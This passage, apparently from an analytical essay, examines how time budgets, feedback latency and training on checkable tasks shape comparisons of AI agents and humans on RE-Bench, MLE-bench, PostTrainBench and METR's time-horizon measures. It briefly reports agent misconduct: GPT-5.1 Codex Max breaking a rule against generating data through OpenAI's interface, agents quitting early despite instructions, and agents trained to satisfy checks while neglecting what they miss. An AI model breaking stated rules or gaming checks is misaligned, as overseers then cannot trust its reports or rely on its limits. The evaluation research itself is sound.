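In RE-Bench, an extra day usually gives a better result, whereas it would change nothing for someone who has already fixed a bug. The "eight hours" is therefore one point on a curve of score against time. Suppose people average 0.1 after two hours, 0.4 after four and 0.6 after eight. METR could turn the same code and scoring function into a two-hour, four-hour or eight-hour task by setting the pass mark at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. All three would be legitimate, but an agent might well always pass the two-hour version and never pass the eight-hour one.

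This works as long as people's average score keeps rising. If they stop making progress after five hours, their average score is the same after five, eight or 20 hours, and any of those times could be the task's length. METR's choice of eight hours would then mostly reflect how long it paid people to work.

Long training runs make the curve climb in steps. In the invented task, the score can't change until the six-hour run ends, seven hours after the start. With a GPU twice as fast, the run would end four hours after the start. The task would be three hours shorter, even though the person did the same work and got the same result. The length of a task like this therefore depends partly on the hardware the testers provided.

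An RE-Bench result makes more sense as a comparison of two curves, one for humans and one for agents. In 2024 they crossed somewhere between two and eight hours. METR notes that RE-Bench and PaperBench both show such a crossing but don't use it to rate agents. It has proposed a measure that rates agents by where the curves cross, with money in place of time. METR also criticizes the time horizon method more broadly for not fully specifying how much computing power, calendar time or access to the scoring function an agent or a person may use. This matters little while agents stop improving early, but it matters more once they can make good use of a larger budget.

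### What agents do with ten or 24 hours

MLE-bench involves three different time spans. Chan and colleagues gave agents 24 hours of wall-clock time per competition, including training. They rated each competition's difficulty by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time to train any models. The easiest group takes under two hours and the hardest more than ten. An agent that wins a medal in an "under two hours" competition may therefore have spent most of a day training models. The human competitors whose results set the medal thresholds often had weeks or months of calendar time.

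Agents in 2024 used the 24 hours badly. Chan and colleagues tried three scaffolds. With two of them, agents tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving their solutions for the full time. The third, AIDE, prompts the model repeatedly until time runs out or it has produced 500 candidate solutions. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, and in 0.8% and 4.4% with the other two. Running longer can't explain the whole gap, because AIDE's developers built it for Kaggle competitions. With all three scaffolds, agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run, and some launched jobs that overloaded the machine and ended the attempt.

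An agent can fit more experiments into a fixed number of hours by running jobs in parallel. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they checked several logs and found no attempt to use it. GPT-4o's medal rate was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, all within the margin of error. So its medals can't have depended much on heavy training, and a 24-hour limit doesn't by itself mean that an agent has learned to handle long jobs.

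In the 100-hour experiment, GPT-4o won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours and then gained medals more slowly. Sometimes the count fell because AIDE had replaced a good solution with a worse one that it wrongly judged to be better.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is newer than RE-Bench and closer to current AI research. It gave agents ten hours on one H100 to train a small language model for a particular benchmark, such as school mathematics or Python programming. The agents started with no code or data and had to find or make both. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 32.9% with the same ten hours.

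Rank and colleagues describe how one agent spent its time during an attempt. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had to improve the Python programming of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. It checked a timer script, which showed 9 hours and 59 minutes left, and confirmed that the untrained model solved none of a sample of problems. After some research, it prepared about 203,000 training examples and started a training run. The command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when the training was 38% complete and had nine hours still to go. With 3 hours and 57 minutes left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. This training run finished, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%.

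More than half of the budget went to a job that could not have finished in time. The full run would have taken 14 hours and 43 minutes, and its progress display should have made the problem obvious fairly soon. A person who made the same mistake would probably have checked the display and stopped the job. The agent recovered sensibly once it regained control, but it made all of its measured progress in the last four hours.

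Other agents, such as those based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, typically stopped within two or three hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex took less than two even on its high reasoning setting. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped well before ten hours. A ten-hour limit only caps how long an agent can work, so setting one doesn't make a test a measure of ten-hour work.

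They suggest that agents would score higher if something pushed them to use the full time, since longer runs with the same scaffold tended to score better. That is plausible but uncertain, because a run that goes wrong may both end early and score badly. Their test of different time limits is better evidence. With one hour, agents averaged about 10–12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

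Agents also stop early in METR's own data. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause and found that o1 had abandoned the task too soon in 16 of 32, compared with 8 of 31 for an early version of GPT-4. They caution that o1's failures came on harder tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

In a long session, an agent's record of its work can outgrow the amount of text that the model can take in. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted at about two and a half hours that the rules forbade it to generate training data through OpenAI's interface. At around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it did so. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context by then. Unlike four two-hour attempts, an eight-hour attempt can therefore test memory as well as research skill.

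Unlike most of these accounts, *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) measures how much of an agent's time is spent waiting. Its agents prepare data, train models and submit the results for grading, and it breaks down the elapsed time by activity. Waiting for training, plus submission and grading, took between 35% and 95% of the total, depending on the run. When the goal was to improve at competition mathematics, the share was 76–91%. Including grading overstates the time spent waiting for training alone. But agents spent less time waiting than the jobs took to run, because some training ran in the background while the agents did other things.

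With shares like these, a faster model gains little within a fixed budget. If waiting and grading take 80% of the elapsed time, an agent that does everything else twice as fast cuts the total time by 10%. The saving is 2.5% if their share is 95%, and about a third if it is 35%. An agent could gain more by stopping hopeless experiments early or preparing the next one while the current one runs.

*AgentTime* (2026) sets out to test directly whether agents know how long things take. It removes the usual time limits from 222 tasks, gives every agent a clock to check, and tells the agent how long to work. Each task has three runs, each with a different requested duration. This design separates an agent's ability to manage time from the effect of being cut off by a limit.

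### Limits on time, tokens and experiments

Recent tests set wall-clock limits ranging from a few minutes to a full day. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a predictive model from a table of data. *1GC-7RC* (2026) has seven tasks that require training a model from scratch, with 40 to 120 minutes for each. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) still uses 24 hours for PaperBench and for the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench.

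Tests with the same time limit can give agents different amounts of compute. Chan and colleagues ran MLE-bench on an Nvidia A10, a fairly modest GPU, while the 2026 study used an H20, a much larger one. An agent with an H20 can do more training in the same 24 hours. Testers also differ in what they time. In TML-Bench, the clock covers reading, training and writing the final file, but stops before scoring. In VibeTraining-Bench, submission and grading are part of the elapsed time and can take up a good deal of it.

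Some tests don't limit time. *FML-bench* (2026), which has 18 machine learning research tasks, limits the number of steps, where a step is one run of the task's validation command. Calls to the language model don't count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between experiments. Similarly, many Kaggle competitions let people submit up to five entries a day for a public score. A cap on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, has nearly the opposite effect because thinking uses up the budget and waiting uses almost none of it. The Claude Opus 4.5 run that lost nearly six hours to one training job cost only $4.62 in model fees over its 9 hours and 20 minutes.

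| Limit | Cost of a six-hour training run | Cost of an hour of reasoning | Effect of a faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Six hours | One hour | More experiments fit |
| Tokens | Almost nothing | A large number of tokens | None on the budget |
| Validation runs | One step, if the agent validates once | Nothing | None on the budget |

Whether a limit is set in tokens or hours can change which agent looks better. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many tokens on its high reasoning setting as on medium, but only about a third more time, so a token limit would put high reasoning at a greater disadvantage than a time limit would. Medium also scored higher, 19.7% against 17.2%, though the gap may be noise.

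A limit on validation runs suits research with slow experiments because a long run uses no more of the budget than a short one, so the limit doesn't push agents toward quick experiments. But it also ignores the time a real laboratory loses while waiting for results. A wall-clock limit counts that time. To include a week-long experiment, however, the limit would have to be longer than a week, and testers would have to pay for the GPU throughout. Even at 24 hours per attempt, one pass through MLE-bench's 75 competitions takes 1,800 GPU hours.

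## Why fast feedback favours agents

A time budget also limits how often anyone can learn from a mistake. A researcher who finds out within a minute whether a change helped can test several changes in eight hours, even if she thinks hard about each one. If every test needs a six-hour training run, both she and a much faster agent can finish only one.

Feedback latency is the time between trying something and learning how well it did. It includes any time the job spends in a queue, the run, the grading, and any delay before someone looks at the result. The researcher in the first section submitted her job at ten in the morning and read the result at nine the next day, so her feedback latency was 23 hours. An agent would have seen the result when the job ended at four in the morning, after 18 hours.

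### How many tries fit in a budget

Let *B* be the time budget, *a* the time spent thinking and writing code for each try, and *s* the time it takes to get a score, including any training run. If nothing else happens during the run, then

number of tries = *B* / (*a* + *s*)

Suppose an agent needs five minutes of thinking per try and a person needs 60. The table applies these made-up figures to an eight-hour budget.

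| Scoring time | Agent's tries | Person's tries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 80 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| 10 minutes | 32 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 50 minutes | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 hours | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.15 |

The budget cancels out of the ratio, which is (60 + *s*) / (5 + *s*) with *s* in minutes. The ratio is 12 when scoring is instant and approaches 1 as scoring gets slower. Most of the agent's advantage is gone once scoring takes 50 minutes, which is less than the person's thinking time. A faster agent wouldn't get much of it back. With two-hour scoring, an agent that needed no thinking time at all would get four tries instead of 3.8.

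People can also think during a run. If all the thinking for the next try can overlap with the current run, each try takes *a* or *s*, whichever is longer. With one-minute scoring, the agent gets 96 tries and the person gets eight. With two-hour scoring, both get four, so the agent's speed gives it no advantage. If only the person thinks ahead and the agent waits for its command to return, the person gets slightly more tries than the agent.

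The drawback of thinking ahead is that she has to plan the next experiment before she knows how the current one turned out. If half of her thinking has to wait for the result, each try takes 150 minutes and she gets 3.2 tries.

Running jobs in parallel has the same drawback. With 25 GPUs, an agent could start a new two-hour run every five minutes, or 12 an hour, just as if scoring were instant. But it would have to choose about two dozen experiments before it saw the first result. However many GPUs it had, it could still run only three experiments in eight hours if each one built on the last. Parallel runs may be fine for comparing 25 learning rates, but they are much less useful for debugging, where what to try next depends on the last result.

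### What the extra tries are worth

When feedback is fast, a person has to choose experiments much better than an agent to match its results, though ten times as many tries doesn't mean ten times as much progress. Suppose each of the agent's tries has an independent 2% chance of producing the improvement that a task requires. With 80 tries, the agent has about an 80% chance of finding the improvement at least once. A person with eight tries needs an 18% chance per try to do as well, about nine times the agent's. If scoring takes two hours, the agent completes three tries and the person two, so she needs only a 3% chance per try. An expert could plausibly choose experiments 1.5 times as well as an agent, but nine times as well is much less plausible.

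The simple model probably overstates how much the agent gains from extra tries, since its tries often resemble each other, as they did in MLE-bench. Some of the gain may also be noise. If 80 solutions are equally good but their scores vary randomly, the best score will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value, compared with about 1.4 for eight solutions. An agent that keeps the best of 80 scores will therefore look better than a person who keeps the best of eight, even if neither has improved anything.

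*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem in tests where agents designed training data for language models. Their strategies improved steadily on the benchmarks used during the research, but the gains varied on benchmarks held back until later. An agent that repeatedly optimises one signal can overfit to it, learning the signal's quirks along with whatever is useful. Fast feedback makes overfitting easier, so a fair comparison needs a test that neither the agent nor the person could consult.

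### RE-Bench's tasks by scoring time

Wijk and colleagues found that human experts in RE-Bench ran the scoring function 3.4 times an hour on average, while agents ran it about 25 or 37 times, depending on the scaffold. A full round of thinking and scoring therefore took people about 18 minutes and agents about two. This is close to the tenfold difference in the one-minute example, although many of the agents' tries were small adjustments that an expert might not have scored separately.

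The averages cover tasks with very different waits. In the kernel task, participants have to speed up a program that runs in a tiny fraction of a second, so a score can come back almost at once. In the fine-tuning task, better solutions also bring faster feedback. The starting script allows at most 12 scores an hour, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second version would allow 76.

The other five tasks give slower or less direct feedback. Most of them require training before there is much to score, and the Rust scaffold has to call a language model on a set of problems. In the task with hidden scores, participants can learn only from their own small training runs.

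The kernel task best illustrates the claim that agents do well when scoring is nearly instant. One agent, based on o1-preview, wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts did. That kernel came from the best of many agent runs, however, and other runs made the program faster just by adjusting the starting code. This is what one would expect if agents win by making many quick attempts, but writing the winning kernel also took skill.

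Agents also had some success on tasks with slower scoring. One agent got a high score on the chatbot task by adjusting the starting solution, but that score was partly luck. Training and grading are both noisy in this task, and the same solution scored lower when Wijk and colleagues ran it again.

Seven tasks are too few to settle whether scoring time explains the agents' lead over humans. A rank correlation between the two would need to be about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as size and how precisely they are specified. The kernel task is quick to score, but it also asks for only one short program and has one number to minimise.

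The number of tries also can't explain the benchmark's best-known result, that agents led with two hours and humans led with 32. If both work at a steady rate, an agent with ten times as many tries as a person in two hours should still have ten times as many in 32. People lose more time at the start, though, because they take longer to read the instructions and code. Suppose that takes a person 90 minutes and an agent five. With one-minute scoring, the agent gets 39 times as many tries in two hours and 12 times as many in eight. This would shrink the agent's lead but could never put the human ahead. People can only get ahead if their tries are better than the agent's, or improve more as they learn from earlier results.

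### Experiments that take five minutes

Researchers can often get faster feedback by replacing a slow experiment with a smaller one. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, participants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The starting time was 45 minutes, and in 2025 participants got it below three. Eight hours is enough for ten full runs at 45 minutes each or 160 at three minutes each, so each record made the next improvement quicker to test.

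*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the contest's records into tasks. Agents got the training code behind one record and had to match the improvement in the next. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints about what the improvement was. Although runs lasted only minutes, these agents often couldn't turn a known idea into code that ran faster. Agents have improved a lot since, but the result shows that fast feedback isn't sufficient.

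In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a small project called *autoresearch*. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks its error on text held back from training. It keeps the change if the error fell, discards it if not, and starts again. Karpathy estimated about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 overnight. The formula gives 12 an hour only if the agent spends no time thinking, and ten if it thinks for one minute per experiment.

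Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried roughly 700 changes to one of his small models and found about 20 that helped, a success rate of about 3%. Those 20 changes also worked on a larger model, where together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. If each experiment had taken two hours on a single machine, the agent could have made only 24 tries in two days, and at the same success rate it would be expected to find less than one improvement.

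This shows how agents could help with research that normally has slow feedback. The agent never had to wait for the larger model because the small one was a quick and apparently reliable substitute. The method works as long as improvements carry over from small runs to large ones. Researchers would still need large runs to find out where they don't, and those would be slow for an agent too.

### Training on tasks that a program can check

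Agents may do well on tasks that can be scored quickly mainly because AI companies train them on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Newsroom America notes that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

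Fast feedback also allows more tries during training. If an attempt takes five minutes and scoring takes one, a machine that handles one attempt at a time can complete 240 a day. If scoring takes two hours, it completes fewer than 12. A company could run more machines, but it would have to pay for about 20 times as many to collect the same number of scores. Agents could therefore be at a disadvantage on tasks with slow feedback because they had less training on them, even if they had enough tries during the test.

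In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa argues that this affects nearly every automatically graded benchmark, because anything a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, benchmark designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the environments AI companies use for training, which he says is hard.

Progress across benchmarks mostly fits this explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found it in three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration in WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code without external tools. Programs can score that code too, but Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of set-up. The comparison is weak because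 WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

Comparisons between subjects also favour training over the number of tries as an explanation. According to Kwa's note, time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Yet a click usually shows its effect on the screen at once, whereas a person or model working on a proof may get no external feedback until the end. If quick feedback during a task mattered most, horizons should be longer for computer use than for mathematics. Kwa attributes the weak results on computer use partly to poor perception, and an agent that misreads the screen gains little from seeing it quickly.

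METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it assesses their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. The number of tries can't explain this drop, because it comes from a change in grading. Training could explain it if it taught agents to satisfy the checks and neglect whatever the checks leave out.

There is fairly good evidence that agents have improved fastest on work that programs can check. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused this is more circumstantial. AI companies choose training tasks partly because models are already close to solving them, and outsiders can't compare two otherwise identical models with and without this training.

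### Choosing which experiment to run

An agent with poor judgement about experiments can still do well when testing an idea takes a minute, because it can quickly discard bad ideas and try others. Choosing well matters much more when a test takes six hours. For example, one PostTrainBench agent spent more than half of its ten hours on a training run that couldn't finish in time, and faster coding could not have recovered those hours.

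*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for a research project. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced finished papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as providing credentials, repairing the scaffold or extending a deadline.

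Expert reviewers were much less impressed by the agents' research choices. In the first project, on AI personas, they complained that the agents seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand and had barely justified the size and coverage of the training data. In the second project, on TabPFN, a model for tables of data, they found no original positive contribution. Final reviews by agents also criticised the hand-picked traits, calling them the "friendliest possible case". So agents could recognise afterwards at least some of the weaknesses they hadn't avoided when planning the work.

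This supports the idea that judgement now lags behind engineering, but two projects are a small sample. Reviewers criticise many human papers too, and these case studies don't compare the agents with people doing the same projects. They also don't show that slow feedback caused the problem, since the agents got results from hundreds of experiments and still tested questions that reviewers found too easy or already answered.

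### Messiness and the choice of benchmark tasks

Quickly scored tasks also tend to be small, self-contained and well specified, and any of those features could make them easier for agents. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such differences by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. A task gets a point for each factor that applies. Several of the factors concern feedback:

- The task comes with no way for the agent to verify its work.
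- Scoring isn't purely automatic.
- The instructions don't spell out how scoring works.
- It is hard to tell what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Others penalise limited resources, changing environments, irreversible mistakes, novelty, and situations the agent can't easily reset. The last matters for experiments because someone who can't restore the starting point can't simply try again.

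The benchmark's tasks had an average messiness rating of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15, so their data provide no direct evidence about tasks that messy. Among the tasks they rated, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what a task's length predicted.

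Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no plateau on the messier half. If that continues, messiness will delay progress but not stop it. Critics have put more weight on the success rates themselves than on the trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half. Both observations are accurate, but they describe models from 2025 and earlier, and success rates on those tasks should be much higher today.

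The ratings are good evidence that something about messy tasks makes them harder for agents than their length alone would predict. They are of little use for judging the effect of feedback latency, because they cover whether feedback exists and how clear it is, but not how long it takes to arrive. A training task that reports an exact score after six hours could get the same rating as one that reports it after six seconds. A total score also doesn't show which factors make the tasks harder. To separate their effects, METR would need many more tasks than the original study had.

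The way testers choose tasks may make the problem worse. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests that a machine can mark as pass or fail select for well-defined work and leave out the messiness of real jobs. He applies this criticism to every benchmark, but credits METR with understanding the gap and working on it. Kwa adds in his note that designers mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but may manage within a year or two, which can also bias the selection. If testers rarely build messy tasks or tasks with slow scoring, agents may seem to do best with fast, clear feedback partly because nearly all the measurements come from tasks that provide it.

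### METR's November 2026 update

When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it acknowledged that even the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Its November update adds the longer TH2 tasks, whose lengths rely on estimates. It also adds coding and optimisation tasks and a smaller set of tasks that require judgement.

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on the largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months (110 days). Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is almost the same as the 109 days that the original suite gave for models released since 2024. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a faster 89 days for the same period, but the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown because the new estimate covers newer models and different tasks.

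The evidence for rapid growth on checkable tasks is strong, because several task suites and methods of analysis show it. The 27-hour figure is less certain. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals for horizons in METR's earlier data by 14%. He also identified a possible bias that he couldn't test without more information from METR. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short, which could distort both the horizons and the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how difficulty for AI changes with human time, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

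On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. This is a large change from RE-Bench in 2024, where humans led once the budget reached eight hours. The newer results also suggest that agents do not win only by trying small changes very quickly, since both good ideas and many attempts help on optimisation tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues also report somewhat worse results on tasks that cost more. Fewer tries could explain this if the extra cost comes from expensive experiments, because an agent can afford fewer of them and each usually takes longer. But costly tasks also tend to be larger and more complicated. The difference is modest, and the results don't show which of these features causes it.

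The results on judgement are more mixed. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still scored "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. The higher score suggests that models are improving at this fairly quickly.

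In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This result helps separate the effect of clear feedback from that of fast feedback. Scoring an argument takes no training run, so time spent waiting on compute can't explain the gap. The task's size can't explain it either, since an argument is much smaller than a software project. However, the task has no program to check whether a score is right.

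The gap in judgement is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for progress on checkable work, because it comes from a few tasks and METR's staff had to decide what counted as a useful evaluation. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said much more work is needed.

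It is also easy to read too much into these results about slow experiments. Clear feedback can be slow, and quick feedback can be unclear:

| | Feedback within minutes | Feedback after hours or days |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The running time of a GPU kernel | The final error of a large training run |
| Unclear | One reader's opinion of an argument | Whether a new research direction was worth pursuing |

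Most benchmark results belong in the top left cell, and METR's judgement tasks in the bottom row. Research with long training runs often belongs in the top right, because researchers know exactly what they want to measure but have to wait for the result. The ten-hour runs in PostTrainBench are some of the closest evidence for that cell, but even in those runs an agent can score a partly trained model long before its time runs out.

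### Telling the explanations apart

A fairly simple experiment could separate some of these explanations. Testers could delay every score in the kernel task by an hour, leaving the code, instructions and scoring function unchanged. With the made-up thinking times from the start of this section, the agent would then get 1.8 times as many tries as the person, down from about ten times as many. Testers could also keep the scores instant but limit the agent and the person to the same number of scores, much as FML-bench already limits validation runs.

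| Explanation for the agent's lead | If every score arrives an hour late | If both get the same number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets more tries | The lead shrinks sharply | The lead mostly disappears |
| The agent has trained on similar tasks | The lead mostly remains | The lead mostly remains |
| The task is small and well specified | The lead mostly remains | The lead mostly remains |

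If agents have weaker judgement than a person, she would do better when both get the same number of scores, because she would use each one better. Testers could check this by letting an expert choose the experiments while an agent writes the code and runs them. If the expert's choices help much more when scores are slow, weak judgement holds agents back on long experiments. If they help equally with fast and slow scores, agents have a general weakness in research that has little to do with the wait for scores.

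Neither change to the kernel task would show whether agents do well because of their training or because the task is small and well specified. Separating the two would take small tasks that programs can't check, such as METR's test with philosophical arguments, and large tasks that programs can check, such as the longer ones in TH2. Models did poorly on the philosophy test and have horizons of up to 27 hours on the longer TH2 tasks. The evidence is modest, since there was only one philosophy test, but it suggests that whether a program can check the work matters more than the size of the task.

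The number of tries almost certainly explains part of agents' success with fast scoring, but how large a part is unknown. Solid arithmetic and the pace measured in RE-Bench support this explanation. An hour's delay on each score would be easy to add to most RE-Bench tasks, but METR would have to pay experts for another full set of eight-hour sessions to learn how much the delay hurts people's performance.

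## Measuring in active human time or money instead

RE-Bench gives participants eight hours and the clock runs while they wait, so an hour's delay before every score would quickly use up their time. If METR counted only the time people spend working, the same delay would not count. If it counted money, the delay would add only what testers pay for idle GPUs and people. METR tried both units in 2026, using active human time in a pilot study of researchers and money in a measure it calls the expenditure horizon.

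### A pilot with eight active hours

METR published the pilot on 30 November 2026. Every participant had eight hours of active time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

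Both groups had AI, so the 1.8 is the gain from using a better model. It doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It is also a rough first estimate, because it comes from a single task in a pilot.

The speed-up depends on when METR compares the groups. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had reached its final result after five hours and then stopped improving. A comparison at eight hours would still make Fable 5 look 1.8 times as fast, but a comparison at five hours would have given 5 / 4.4, or about 1.1. A speed-up based on the time to reach one score is most informative when both groups are still improving.

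Waiting could also make the speed-up in elapsed time quite different from the speed-up in active time. If each group spent six hours waiting for training runs on top of its active time, the totals would be 14 hours for Opus 4.6 and 10.4 hours for Fable 5, a speed-up of 1.35. One group might also wait longer than the other, since a stronger model might suggest more ambitious experiments. If the Fable 5 group waited ten hours and the Opus 4.6 group four, Fable 5 would reduce active human time but take 14.4 hours to reach a result that Opus 4.6 reached in 12.

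The difference is probably small for this task. RE-Bench has a similar task, whose starting script takes five minutes to run. If the pilot's script is about as fast, people will mostly have waited a few minutes at a time, and many will have stayed at their desks.

People who work with agents also wait for the agent itself. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa lists what one would need to time in order to turn a time horizon into a research speed-up: prompting the AI, waiting for it to generate, checking its output and writing code by hand. He adds that this would take rich data, such as screen recordings. It is unclear whether waiting for the AI to generate counts as active time, because people watching its output may be supervising it or just waiting, and timing them doesn't show which.

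### Timing one person with several agents

Active human time is harder to measure when someone starts another agent while waiting. METR (2026) ran into this problem in a study that began in August 2025, in which 57 experienced open-source developers worked on more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI, and they recorded how long the task took. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier METR study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newcomers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

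METR doesn't trust these figures. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mainly blame selection. Some developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues also consider the recorded times unreliable for people who run several agents at once. Developers said they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say afterwards how long the first task had taken.

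In a made-up example, a developer has three tasks that would each take her two hours by hand. With AI, each needs 15 minutes of her attention, and then an agent works alone for 45 minutes. She starts each task as soon as an agent takes over the previous one, so the three tasks end after 60, 75 and 90 minutes.

| How she records her time | Total for three tasks | Speed-up over six hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
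| From start to finish of each task, added up | 3 hours | 2 |
| From the first start to the last finish | 1.5 hours | 4 |
| Only the time she gives to the tasks | 45 minutes | 8 |

She could honestly record her time in any of these three ways. The first counts some minutes two or three times, because the tasks overlap. The second is right if she has nothing else to do, and the third is right if she spends the remaining 45 minutes on other useful work. If developers in a study use different methods, the average doesn't mean much.

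In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng tried to get the times from computer records instead. She collected 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of METR's technical staff. She divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted each window once if the person had typed at least one message in it, even if they were active in several sessions. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output without AI.

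This avoids double counting but measures active time only roughly. If the developer in the example typed a single message per task, Deng's method would record 30 minutes, though she worked for 45. It would also record 30 minutes if each message had taken her ten seconds.

By this measure, people finished their Claude Code tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng treats the savings as a soft upper bound on the true productivity gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. She can't show that running more agents caused the larger savings, but she thinks trials in which people do one task at a time, as in METR's, may understate how much AI can help them.

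Most people don't yet work like the top user in Deng's data. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which analyses a month of Claude Code activity, found that 84% of users ran at most two agents at a time. But even two agents are enough to cause the timing problem. At the other extreme, Epoch AI found that a small but growing share of contributor-days in OpenAI's Codex repository produced output that would take more than 24 hours of unaided work.

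The November pilot deals with the selection problem, because everyone gets the same task and nobody has to work without AI. Having only one task also reduces the overlap, although participants could still run several agents on the same script. Research with long training runs would bring the overlap back. A researcher who works on a second project during a six-hour wait loses no active time on the first, but the first project's result may sit unread until she finishes what she is doing.

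### The expenditure horizon, step by step

Measuring in money avoids the need to decide when a person counts as working, as long as we know what she was paid for. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham, Manish Shetty and two colleagues at METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

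METR finds it in three steps:

1. It lets the agent work on an optimisation problem and records the improvement against the money spent so far. This gives the agent's curve, *s*_A(*x*).
2. It estimates how much people improve the same problem for the same money. This gives the human curve, *s*_H(*x*).
3. It looks for the budget at which the two curves cross.

In a survey of such measures for METR (2026), Cunningham gives the formal definition:

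expenditure horizon = sup{*x* ≥ 0 : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)}

Here "sup" (supremum) means the upper end of the set of budgets at which the agent does at least as well as the person. Cunningham notes that *x* could also stand for tokens or time, as long as both curves use the same unit.

Unlike a time horizon, this approach uses the full score and a stated budget. METR considers money the most informative unit for a company deciding whether to pay for researchers or for agents. One can convert the result back into human hours at a given wage, but METR finds this awkward when experiments account for much of the cost. At $150 an hour, a $10,000 agent run becomes 67 human hours. If GPUs account for 80% of the cost, 53 of those hours represent GPU rental.

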